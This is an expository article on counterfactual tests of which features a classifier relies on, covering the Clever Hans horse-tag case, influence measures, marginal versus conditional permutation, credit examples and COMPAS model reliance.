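# Counterfactual tests of which features a classifier relies on

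## What it means for a classifier to rely on a feature

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on labelled examples and usually judge it by its accuracy on a test set, which contains examples from the same population that they kept out of training. Inputs from that population are called in-distribution data. Test accuracy measures how often the classifier's answers are right, but not which features of the input produced them. A counterfactual test is a way to find out, by changing one feature while holding the rest of the input fixed and comparing the outputs.

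The horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs long used as an image recognition benchmark, show why it is useful to test which features a classifier relies on. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older design that condenses small patches of an image into summary statistics and applies a linear rule to them. The network was well ahead over all twenty object classes, but the two nearly tied on horses, with an average precision (a score for ranking the horse pictures above the rest) of 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network.

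About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom edge, which nobody had noticed. Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to the Fisher vector model's score highlighted that area, so Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, edited the pictures to test whether the tag mattered. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

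More test pictures from the same source would not have exposed this. Roughly a fifth of the new horses would also have carried the tag, and the two scores would again have been close. Someone who already suspected the tag could have scored the tagged and untagged pictures separately, since the two classifiers do not agree on every picture. But separate scoring fails when two features always occur together. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example with two binary inputs that are always equal and a classifier $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. If we add a second classifier, $g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, it returns the same answer as $f$ on every input that occurs, so the two have the same accuracy on the whole population and on any subgroup of it. They differ only on (0,1) and (1,0), which are off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that would rarely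 or never occur in the population. Telling $f$ from $g$ therefore requires constructing one of these inputs and running the classifier on it.

### Reliance is not correlation

$f$ and $g$ differ in causal reliance. A classifier relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes its output. An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value instead of observing the value it already has. A counterfactual pair is two inputs meant to differ in only one feature.

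Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define a classifier's output as not depending on feature $j$ if some function $g$ of the other features alone satisfies $f(x)=g(x_{-j})$ for every possible input $x$. One change in output when only feature $j$ changes is therefore enough to show reliance, but a thousand pairs with unchanged output do not prove its absence, because the feature may matter only for untested inputs. Raskutti and colleagues call this notion functional and reserve the word "causal" for whether changing a feature would change the outcome in the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) warns that a model's response to a changed input does not, in general, reveal a real-world cause. For example, the Fisher vector model relies on the tag to classify an image as a horse, but the tag does not cause the animal to be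 a horse.

Reliance also differs from correlation between the feature and the label. That correlation is a property of the data, and it was present for both classifiers tested on the horse pictures. A classifier can even rely completely on a feature that doesn't correlate with the label. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two independent coin tosses with a label that is 1 exactly when the coins differ. Neither coin alone correlates with the label, but a classifier that is always right changes its answer whenever someone turns over one coin.

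A feature can correlate with a classifier's output even when the classifier doesn't rely on it. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. A network that gets the orientation right will mostly answer "horizontal" on red bars, so its output correlates strongly with colour. But when Goyal and colleagues changed only the colour of the bars, the network's answers stayed the same. A correlation-based explanation method still gave colour an importance of 1.0.

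The arithmetic is plainest in the two-input case. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ again, with both inputs equal to 1 half of the time. Among inputs where $x_2$ happens to be 1, the average output is 1, and where $x_2$ happens to be 0 it is 0, a perfect correlation with a feature that does nothing. Now set $x_2$ by hand and draw $x_1$ from its usual distribution. With Judea Pearl's symbol "do" for an intervention,

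$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_2=x_2]=x_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(X_2=x_2)]=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The second average is one half whatever value $x_2$ takes.

The copyright tag is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the task is about. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed formal definition of the term. One proposal, in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target, beyond what the core features supply, in the training population but not in the population the model is used on. By that definition, the tag is not spurious for someone who only classifies PASCAL VOC pictures, which is perhaps why the benchmark score did not reveal the problem.

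A proxy is a feature that carries information about another feature, as a postcode may about race. Raskutti and colleagues measure this as the information a feature gives about a protected attribute beyond what all the other features give. This measure misses proxies that duplicate each other. If a record holds both a postcode and a district name, and each determines the other, neither adds information beyond what the other features give, so neither counts as a proxy, even though a classifier could use either one in place of race.

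### Three kinds of test

"Change one feature and hold the rest fixed" covers at least three different procedures, and they do not rest on equally firm ground.

The simplest counterfactual test is a column test, which overwrites one entry in a table, such as the income in a credit application. It is always well defined, because the program returns an output for any permitted combination of values. The test also needs no theory of how income depends on age or schooling. Janzing and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a person's true feature from the number entered into the program. The test changes only the number, so it only has to assume that the program's inputs cause its outputs. The resulting record may be absurd, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment. The output on that record is still a fact about the classifier, though possibly one that never matters in use.

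In an edit test, someone rewrites a text or alters an image so that a concept changes. The input contains only words or pixels, with no separate variable for a concept such as "beard" or "cheerful tone", so the tester has to decide what counts as changing the concept. Goyal and colleagues therefore define the effect of a concept relative to a process that generates images. For example, pasting a stock picture of a car into a street scene can give a different effect from the process that brings cars into real streets. Their definition also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed, which fails if, for instance, two concepts exclude each other.

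Editors also make changes they were not asked to make. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score the responses of language models, and used a language model to rewrite texts so that a single attribute, such as sentiment, was flipped. The rewrites nearly always corrected typing errors too, so comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effect of sentiment with that of spelling. *RATE* therefore rewrites the rewrite back to the original sentiment and compares the two rewritten versions, which both have corrected spelling. This gives the right average effect if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their influence on the score simply adds to that of sentiment. The second assumption is a little awkward because it concerns the inner workings of the model being tested.

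A whole-record test requires working out what a person's entire record would have been if some attribute had been different. Swapping a word in the record does not show this. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), who audit language models on descriptions of patients in *Instability Floors*, say that changing the demographic descriptor tests whether the output is invariant to that string, and is not a causal counterfactual. A causal counterfactual needs a causal model, in which each variable is a function of its causes and its own background noise. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) describe how to compute a counterfactual by inferring the noise from what actually happened, setting the chosen variable to its new value, and recomputing whatever depends on it. In an example they borrow from Pearl, the floor is slippery on a dry summer day with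 the sprinkler on, and the question is whether it would have been slippery with the sprinkler off. The season and the lack of rain carry over from the actual day, so the floor would have been dry.

The causal model of a sprinkler is hardly in dispute, but causal models of people are. In law school admissions, the choice of model determines which parts of an applicant's record would change if the applicant's race were different. Observed data do not settle this choice. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a correlation between two variables is equally consistent with one causing the other and with something else causing both.

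These tests also measure different quantities. The direct effect of a feature is the effect of changing it alone, while the total effect includes the effects of the resulting changes in everything that depends on it. A column test measures the direct effect on the classifier's output, a whole-record test measures the total effect, and an edit test is usually meant to measure the direct effect but may fail to. For example, if a lender's classifier has no race column, race has no direct effect on its output, but the total effect of race may be large if race influences where people live and the classifier relies on postcode.

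### Counting the changes

Suppose a test yields $N$ counterfactual pairs. Write $\hat y_i$ for the decision on pair $i$ with one version of the feature and $\hat y_i'$ for the decision with the other version, each coded 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one. Then

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\neq\hat y_i'], \qquad \text{net gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat y_i'-\hat y_i).$$

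The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues use it for medical decisions, and *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) has an equivalent for edited photographs. The net gap is the average difference in outcome between the two sides, and Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect is a quantity of this kind. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in it, as ten loan applications in versions A and B show:

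| Number of pairs | Decision on version A | Decision on version B | Contribution to flip rate | Contribution to net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | approve | approve | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | reject | reject | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | approve | reject | 2/10 | −2/10 |
| 2 | reject | approve | 2/10 | +2/10 |
| **10** | **5 approvals** | **5 approvals** | **40%** | **0** |

Comparing only the approval rates would show no difference, since both are five out of ten, yet the decision depended on the feature for four applicants. Had all four flips gone from approval to rejection, the flip rate would still be 40%, but the net gap would be minus 40 percentage points. Counting the two kinds of flip separately, as *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) does, shows their direction. In this example, two of the five rejections become approvals and two of the five approvals become rejections.

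A high flip rate can be a fault or a good result, depending on whether the feature should matter. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs each harmful item with a minimally edited harmless one, so a perfect classifier would flip on every pair.

The noise floor is how often a classifier's output flips when nothing relevant has been changed, and it can be high for language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical agent built on a language model ten times on each of sixteen invented patient cases, and its action differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. If changing the patient's race flipped that agent's action 9% of the time, that would be about the rate expected if race had no effect, though it would not rule out an effect.

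### Fairness and robustness

Accuracy doesn't reveal whether a lender's classifier changes its decision when only the applicant's race changes, since two classifiers can be equally accurate when only one of them does this. Raskutti and colleagues read each of the common fairness criteria as a different sense in which the protected attribute should be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires decisions to be statistically independent of the attribute, and equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness is about interventions on the attribute. Raskutti and colleagues state it as equality between two distributions of decisions over the whole population. If the ten loan pairs came from a whole-record test on race, they would meet this criterion, because there are five approvals on each side. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*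 states the criterion for each individual, and four of the ten pairs would fail it.

The other reason to care is robustness, or how well a classifier performs when a correlation in its training data breaks. Classifiers that depend on spurious features often do well on in-distribution data but fail, sometimes badly, after even a small change in the population, according to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025). The Fisher vector model had this weakness with boats as well as horses, because its score for "boat" came mostly from water in the lower part of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that it classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", while in the neural network the outline of the wreck still counted towards "boat".

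## Credit decisions: three classifiers that agree on the data and differ on income

*Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical lender whose younger applicants nearly all have low incomes and whose older applicants nearly all have high ones. It compares three classifiers, which use only income, only age, and a weighted sum of the two. Because age and income are so closely linked, all three make nearly the same decisions and have low error rates. A column test that holds age fixed and varies income separates them. The income classifier's decision changes at some income, the age classifier's never changes, and the weighted sum's changes at an income that depends on the applicant's age.

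The difference may determine whether the lender is acting lawfully. Under US disparate impact law, a business can defend a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others by showing that the practice is necessary. Sen and colleagues note that this defence may cover the use of income, even if one age group then gets more approvals. It may not cover the use of age itself or a correlate such as zip code.

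Ordinary training does not favour the income classifier. Standard methods select the rule with the fewest errors on a sample of past cases, and young applicants with high incomes are too rare in that sample to affect the count much. Sen and colleagues call the resulting problem "covariate shift in causal testing". Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a model learned from and those it receives later. Here the tester creates the mismatch by breaking the correlation between age and income.

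### Influence as a flip rate

To put a number on reliance, Sen and colleagues pick an applicant at random, replace one feature with a value drawn from the whole population, and check whether the decision changes. Write $X$ for the applicant's record, $U_j$ for the new value of feature $j$, and $X_{-j}U_j$ for the record with the new value put in. The influence of feature $j$ on a classifier $h$ is then

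$$\iota_j(h)=P\big(h(X)\neq h(X_{-j}U_j)\big).$$

The new value comes from the feature's marginal distribution, which is the distribution of its values across the population regardless of the other features. A young applicant is therefore as likely as an old one to be assigned a high income.

This is a flip rate in which each applicant and the altered copy form a counterfactual pair. Some draws return the original value, so the rate is lower than if the tester always switched to a different value. For a feature with two equally common values, half of the draws change nothing, so the influence cannot exceed 0.5. Influence also doesn't depend on direction, so a classifier that approves only high incomes has the same income influence as one that approves only low incomes. Permutation importance, an older, related method, shuffles a column and records how much the error rises. Researchers have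 also used it to compare many equally accurate models.

The measure belongs to Quantitative Input Influence (QII), a family that Datta, Sen and Zick introduced in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). The analyst chooses a quantity of interest $Q$, such as the share of women a classifier approves, and computes it on the real population $X$ and again on $X_{-i}U_i$, the same population with feature $i$ redrawn. The influence of feature $i$ is the difference, $Q(X)-Q(X_{-i}U_i)$.

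Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a moving company that uses a classifier to screen job applicants. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The classifier approves 20% of the women. When the analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, the number of approvals does not change, but doing the same with lifting ability increases women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences the women's results more than gender does.

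The number of approvals can stay the same when individual decisions flip in opposite directions, as in the ten loan pairs of the previous section. Sen and colleagues adopted a version that avoids this problem by using each person's own classification as the quantity of interest. QII is then the probability that redrawing the feature changes that person's classification, and its average over the population is $\iota_j(h)$.

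Datta and colleagues also trained several kinds of classifier twice, once with gender among the inputs and once without. One task was to predict arrests from a US survey of young people. For a support vector machine, a standard type of nonlinear classifier, the correlation between gender and the classifier's output rose slightly when gender was removed, from 0.247 to 0.260. The average QII of gender fell from 0.149 to 0, as it must when gender is not an input.

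The correlation survived because other features carry information about gender. QII can help find them if the analyst uses the gap in favourable results between men and women as the quantity of interest. In a classifier that predicted high or low income from US census data, marital status had more influence on that gap than sex did.

Changing one feature at a time can miss what matters to an individual. Suppose a classifier approves only older people with high incomes. A young applicant with a low income would still be rejected if either feature changed alone, but would be approved if both changed. Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people in the census data and found that, for more than half of them, no single feature had any influence on the result. They therefore also redraw several features together and divide the joint effect with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that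 adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one contributes.

### A population with two features

In a simple invented population, half the applicants are young and half are old, and half have a low income and half a high income. Age and income match (young with low, old with high) for 98% of applicants, so 49% are young with a low income, 49% are old with a high income, and 1% fall into each of the two mismatched groups.

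Exactly four classifiers approve the old applicants with high incomes and reject the young ones with low incomes. They differ only in how they treat the young applicants with high incomes and the old ones with low incomes.

| Classifier | Young, high income (1%) | Old, low income (1%) | Influence of income | Influence of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use income | approve | reject | 0.5 | 0 |
| Use age | reject | approve | 0 | 0.5 |
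| Require both | reject | reject | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accept either | approve | approve | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For "use income", the redrawn income differs from the original half of the time and flips the decision whenever it does, so income's influence is 0.5. For "use age", redrawing income never changes the decision. For "require both", income affects the decision only for old applicants, who are half of the population, so its influence is half of 0.5, or 0.25. A weighted sum of age and income, like the third classifier of Sen and colleagues, is equivalent to one of these four classifiers, depending on the weights and the cut-off.

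"Use income" and "use age" disagree on 2% of applicants, or about 20 people in a test set of 1,000. If "use income" is right about ten of them and "use age" is right about the other ten, the two classifiers have the same accuracy. Yet income has an influence of 0.5 on "use income" and none on "use age".

### What accuracy leaves open

Sen and colleagues prove two theorems about this situation. Theorem 1 concerns a set of records that rarely occur in the data but often occur in the test. Suppose that real applicants fall into this set with probability at most $\epsilon$. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that an applicant starts outside the set and lands inside it when the tester redraws feature $j$. Then for any classifier $h$ there are classifiers $h_1$ and $h_2$, each of which disagrees with $h$ on at most a share $\epsilon$ of applicants, such that

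$$\iota_j(h_1)\geq \frac{\gamma}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \iota_j(h_2)\leq 1-\frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

The proof builds a random classifier that keeps the decisions of $h$ outside the rare set and uses a fair coin toss to decide each possible record inside it. This classifier can disagree with $h$ only inside the set, and so for at most $\epsilon$ of applicants. When an applicant's original record is outside the set and the altered record is inside it, the first decision comes from $h$ and the second from a coin toss, so the two differ with probability one half. Such cases have probability $\gamma$, so the influence, averaged over all possible results of the coin tosses, is between $\gamma/2$ and $1-\gamma/2$. At least one set of results gives an influence no lower than this average, which provides $h_1$, and at least one gives an influence no higher, which provides $h_2$.

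In the invented population, the rare set contains the mismatched records, so $\epsilon=0.02$. An applicant starts with a matched record 98% of the time, and redrawing income breaks the match half the time, so $\gamma=0.98\times 0.5=0.49$. Income has no influence on the classifier "use age". By Theorem 1, some classifier disagrees with "use age" on at most 2% of applicants and has an income influence of at least 0.245.

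The table contains every classifier that the coin tosses can produce, because there are only two kinds of mismatched record. The average income influence of these classifiers is 0.25. The proof's figure is 0.005 lower because it counts mismatched applicants whose redrawn record matches as zero.

Theorem 1 adds nothing when a feature's influence already lies between $\gamma/2$ and $1-\gamma/2$, because $h$ itself can then serve as both $h_1$ and $h_2$. This is true of "use income", where income has an influence of 0.5. The table shows that an almost identical classifier can ignore income, but Theorem 1 does not guarantee that such a classifier exists. The theorem therefore gives stronger support to the worry that a feature with no influence could easily have had a lot than to the hope that an auditor can remove a troubling influence without losing accuracy.

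It also proves only that such classifiers exist. Sen and colleagues conclude that ordinary training is "free to choose" which features have influence, but their proof allows any function, including very irregular ones. A method such as logistic regression has less freedom because it can only separate approvals from rejections with a straight boundary, though in the two-feature case a straight line can still produce all four classifiers.

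Theorem 2 gives a condition under which two classifiers must have similar influences. Suppose $h$ and $h'$ disagree on at most a share $\epsilon_1$ of real applicants and at most a share $\epsilon_2$ of the altered records. Then

$$|\iota_j(h)-\iota_j(h')|\leq \epsilon_1+\epsilon_2.$$

The reason is that if the two classifiers agree on both an applicant's record and the altered copy, either both flip on this pair or neither does. A pair can therefore contribute to the difference in influence only if the classifiers disagree on at least one of its records, which has probability at most $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$.

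The "use income" and "use age" classifiers disagree on 2% of real applicants. After the tester redraws income, age and income are independent, so the two classifiers disagree on half of the altered records. The bound on their difference in income influence is 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52, and the actual difference is 0.5. Nearly all of the bound comes from the altered records, and a normal test set contains hardly any records like them.

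The converse of the theorem is false. "Require both" and "accept either" have the same influences for both features but make opposite decisions on every mismatched applicant. An auditor who compares only influence scores could therefore mistake one for the other.

### Adding labels where the data are thin

Theorem 2 suggests fixing this by training the classifier on altered records as well as real ones. Sen and colleagues call their procedure counterfactual active learning. In active learning, the training procedure selects unlabelled examples for someone to label. Here, an auditor chooses a feature, and a labeller gives the right decision for each new record. Each can be a person or a program. The procedure runs as follows.

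1. Train a classifier on the existing data.
2. Compute the influence of every feature.
3. Ask the auditor to pick a feature whose influence looks too high or too low.
4. Draw a batch of records from the data and replace that feature with random values from its marginal distribution.
5. Ask the labeller for the right decision on each of these records.
6. Add the labelled records to the training data, train again, and return to step 2, stopping after a set number of rounds or when the influences settle.

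Suppose the lender in the invented population has 10,000 past cases, and the right decision always follows income. "Use age" is then wrong on about 200 cases, or 2%, so a training method might still produce a classifier that uses it. The auditor notices the high influence of age and asks for 200 records with redrawn ages, about 100 of which are mismatched. After twenty such rounds, the training data contain 14,000 cases, and "use age" is wrong on roughly 2,200, or nearly 16%. A training method that only reduces errors is now much more likely to produce a classifier that uses income.

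If the labeller's decisions had followed age, the new labels would have confirmed the influence that made the auditor suspicious. Sen and colleagues intend the extra information to either correct an influence or show that it was justified. But this also means a biased labeller passes the bias on to the classifier.

They tried the procedure on three datasets. In the adult dataset, taken from the US census, the task is to predict income from 13 demographic features. In the arrests dataset, the task is to predict past arrests from six features in the same youth survey that Datta and colleagues used. The third dataset contains loans from Lending Club, an online lending company, with 19 other financial variables for predicting which loans the lender would write off.

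For each dataset, Sen and colleagues first trained a reference model on all the data. They then removed every record that met a randomly generated condition, which created artificial correlations, and trained a second model on part of what was left. They aimed to bring the second model's influences back to those of the reference model, which also supplied the new labels. Each run had 20 rounds of 200 new labels, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

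With logistic regression, the influences moved close to those of the reference model on all three datasets. They moved faster when the auditor always picked the feature whose influence was furthest from the reference than when the auditor picked at random. This choice made little difference on the arrests data, probably because there were only six features. As a control, Sen and colleagues added ordinary records from the reduced dataset. These barely changed the influences, so the improvement did not come simply from having more labels.

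Accuracy on the reduced dataset did not drop. The error fell on the full dataset, which included the kinds of records missing from the reduced one. In decision trees and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, the influences moved similarly towards those of the reference model.

These experiments show that the procedure can copy a labeller's influences, but they don't show whether those influences are the right ones. The labeller was itself a model that learned from ordinary data, so Theorem 1 applies to it too. Equally accurate reference models could have had different influences wherever the full dataset has few examples. The fastest version of the procedure also relied on an auditor who knew the reference influences exactly, which a real auditor would not.

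Real labels would also be harder to obtain. The trained model labelled every odd record immediately and with equal confidence, but Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller may have to run a real experiment for records far from the data. A lender, for example, might have to grant loans to unusual applicants and wait to see who repays. No such experiment is possible for a record that describes nobody who could exist.

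### The objection to unrealistic records

Many statisticians regard such records as a reason to distrust the test. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats two examples from earlier work, in which shuffling one column of a dataset can produce retired children or people who finished high school before they were born. The census data that Datta and colleagues used raise the same problem. They record both marital status and position in the household, so redrawing marital status alone can create a husband who has never married.

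Hooker, Mentch and Zhou made the fullest case for this objection in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). A model learns from the region where the data lie. When a tester breaks the correlation between two features, the model has to extrapolate, and its output there may depend more on the learning method than on the data.

They demonstrated this with simulated data in which the outcome was $x_1$ plus noise and a second feature, $x_2$, was strongly correlated with $x_1$ but had no effect of its own. They trained 100 neural networks and found that the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. Random forests erred more consistently. Away from the data, a tree still predicts from the training cases in the same leaf (its final group), which it may have formed by splitting on $x_2$. The predictions therefore shifted with $x_2$, and permutation importance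 gave $x_2$ more weight than the simulated outcome justified.

The errors can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house prices, and it explained about 92% of the variation in held-out prices. When they shuffled the share of land zoned for large plots, that feature's importance score was about 220, but it dropped to 0.72 when they restricted the new values to ones consistent with the rest of the record. For one house worth $8,800, the Shapley value calculation included an intermediate prediction of minus one million dollars. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less sensitive to the restriction.

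Critics propose two main alternatives. A tester can draw the new value from its conditional distribution, meaning the values that occur among otherwise similar people. Or the tester can remove the feature, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. In the simulations of Hooker and colleagues, these approaches ranked the features in the same order, and both reduced the importance of the correlated pair. On real hourly bicycle rental data, Hooker and colleagues found that temperature ranked high when they shuffled the column and used the existing model, but low when they trained a new model on the shuffled data, perhaps because other columns held much of the same information.

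Both alternatives give very different results in the invented credit population. If the tester draws a new income from people of the same age, it differs from the original with probability $2\times 0.98\times 0.02=0.0392$. The measured influence of income on "use income" therefore drops from 0.5 to about 0.04, even though income alone decides every case, and it would drop to zero if age and income always matched. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of conditional shuffling, which avoids most extrapolation but understates the importance of highly correlated features. Training a new model without income would lower accuracy by at most two percentage points, because the model could use age instead.

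### The case for intervening anyway

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal draw with the same causal argument that supports the column test. They argue that the values entered into a program cause its output, even if those values describe no real person. Setting someone's recorded income does not change their recorded age, so the distribution of ages should stay the same.

Janzing and colleagues criticize the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package that explains individual predictions with Shapley values. To work out what a model would predict from only some of the features, the theory averages the model's output over the missing features, conditional on the known ones. They argue that this can give credit to a feature the model does not use.

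In the credit population, for example, "use income" approves an old applicant with a high income. The overall approval rate is 0.5. The probability of approval is 1 given only this applicant's income and 0.98 given only their age. If income comes first, it adds 0.5 and age adds nothing. If age comes first, it adds 0.48 and income adds 0.02. Averaged over the two orders, income gets 0.26 and age gets 0.24, so the method divides the attribution almost equally even though the classifier doesn't use age. With marginal draws, income gets the full 0.5 and age gets zero.

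Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical comparisons, but these do little to settle the dispute and support their case less well than their argument about causes does. They used linear functions and defined a feature's correct contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal draws came closer to this than conditional ones, but the marginal method gives exactly that formula for a linear function, so they had already assumed their conclusion when they defined the correct contribution.

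Borgonovo and colleagues criticize the marginal test, but they acknowledge that a variance-based version of the unrestricted measure is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. That property makes the test useful here, because it matters more than a realistic score to an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's program uses age at all. The random forest in the simulation did respond to $x_2$ away from the data. It is correct to report this as a fact about the forest, but not as a fact about what drives the outcome.

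### Which question each test answers

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue for using marginal draws to explain a particular model and conditional draws to explain patterns in the data that many models could have learned. They support each recommendation with an experiment.

One experiment used Lending Club loans and a logistic regression that predicted default. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, calculated with either marginal or conditional draws, and up to ten of the top features were then replaced with their average values, one after another. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more. This is close to guaranteed for a linear model, because the marginal ranking picks out the features whose replacement changes the output most. But those are also the features rejected applicants need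 to know about when they ask what they could change to get a loan from this lender.

Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped but that correlated with the ones it kept. A biologist looking for genes to test next has little interest in which of several correlated genes one model kept.

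Conditional credit for unused features can even help an auditor. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of five-year mortality, and the conditional method still gave it importance because it correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. If the omitted feature were race, an auditor could learn from the same result that the model might be using proxies for race, but not which ones.

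More recent papers mostly accept that the two tests measure different things. Raskutti and colleagues treat such measures as ways to answer separate scientific questions rather than rival estimates of one quantity. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops the conditional approach but describes the choice as unsettled. Gnasso also accepts that the marginal approach can be used to answer a question about intervening on the prediction function. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) keeps marginal sampling as the default and recommends reporting both results when features are strongly correlated. The choice can change the conclusions considerably. On Californian housing data, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.47 to 0.58, where 1 means an identical order.

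Whether the altered records are rare or impossible also matters for credit decisions. Young applicants with high incomes are rare in the invented population, but 100,000 applications would include about 1,000 of them, and "use age" would reject every one. The test's 0.5 overstates how many applicants this affects, because 98% of the flips it counts for "use income" occur when a matched record becomes a mismatched one. The test still correctly identifies which feature decides those 1,000 cases. If a score came entirely from impossible records, such as those of retired children, there would be no such applicants.

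The populations that lenders serve also change. Suppose the share of mismatched applicants rises from 2% to 20%, while young and old applicants remain equally common, as do low and high incomes. "Use income" and "use age" now disagree on one applicant in five. The conditional influence of income on "use income" rises from about 0.04 to 0.32, although the classifier is unchanged. The marginal influence of income stays at 0.5.

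## Recidivism prediction: how far reliance varies among equally accurate models

Judges in the United States increasingly consult risk scores when deciding on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. One much-debated score comes from COMPAS, a commercial program whose owner keeps its workings secret. A column test could show whether the score changes with a defendant's race or sex, but outside researchers can't run the program on records of their choosing. They do have a public dataset, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, that includes COMPAS scores for defendants from Broward County, Florida.

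Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, used these data to study how much, and how little, a model could rely on race and sex while still predicting the COMPAS score well. They analysed 3,373 defendants, all recorded as African-American or Caucasian. The models predicted the COMPAS score for violent recidivism, not whether the person went on to reoffend. The study treated race and sex as one group of features, and age, the number of prior offences, and whether the current charge was a felony as another.

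### Reliance as added error

Fisher and colleagues scramble a feature by giving each person the value that belongs to someone else, and compare the model's error before and after. The model reliance of $f$ on the feature is

$$MR(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)},$$

where $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the ordinary average error and $e_{\text{switch}}$ is the average error after the switch. A value of 1 means that scrambling does not change the error, and a value of 2 means that it doubles. When the feature is really a group, such as race and sex, both values come from the same other person.

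The invented lender from the previous section shows how much this ratio can vary. Suppose half of the applicants in each mismatched group should get a loan. All four classifiers are then wrong about 1% of applicants. Scrambling income makes the decisions of "use income" random, so its error rises to 50% and its reliance on income is 50. The reliance on income is 1 for "use age" and 25.5 for the other two classifiers. Either feature is enough for the task, but at least one is needed, so scrambling both together gives a ratio of 50 for all four classifiers.

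Model reliance measures errors, whereas the influence measure of Sen and colleagues counts changed decisions, so the two can disagree. For example, a score might depend on age and prior offences plus random noise with variance 1, in a population with two equally common races. A model that predicts the score perfectly apart from the noise, but then adds 0.3 for one race and subtracts 0.3 for the other, has an average squared error of 1.09. Scrambling race leaves the error at 1.09, so the model reliance is exactly 1, the same as for a model that ignores race. Yet two people who differ only in race get predictions 0.6 apart.

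### The range in Broward County

To find the range of reliance, an analyst first picks a model class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear models, and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ that predicts well. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error is at most a margin $\epsilon$ above that of the reference:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: e_{\text{orig}}(f)\leq e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\}.$$

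The Rashomon set is named after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Model class reliance is the interval from the smallest to the largest $MR(f)$ in this set.

For the COMPAS scores, Fisher and colleagues chose a flexible class of kernel models, which base each prediction on how similar a person is to people in the training data. They used 500 defendants to set up the class and train the reference model, and the other 2,873 to estimate reliance. The margin was about 10% of the squared error. They also trained models that left out one group of features at a time and compared their error with that of models trained on all the features.

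| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Range across the Rashomon set | 1.00–1.56 | 1.77–3.61 |
| 95% confidence interval for the range | 1.00–1.73 | 1.62–3.96 |
| Error after training without the group, divided by error with it | 0.94 | 1.87 |

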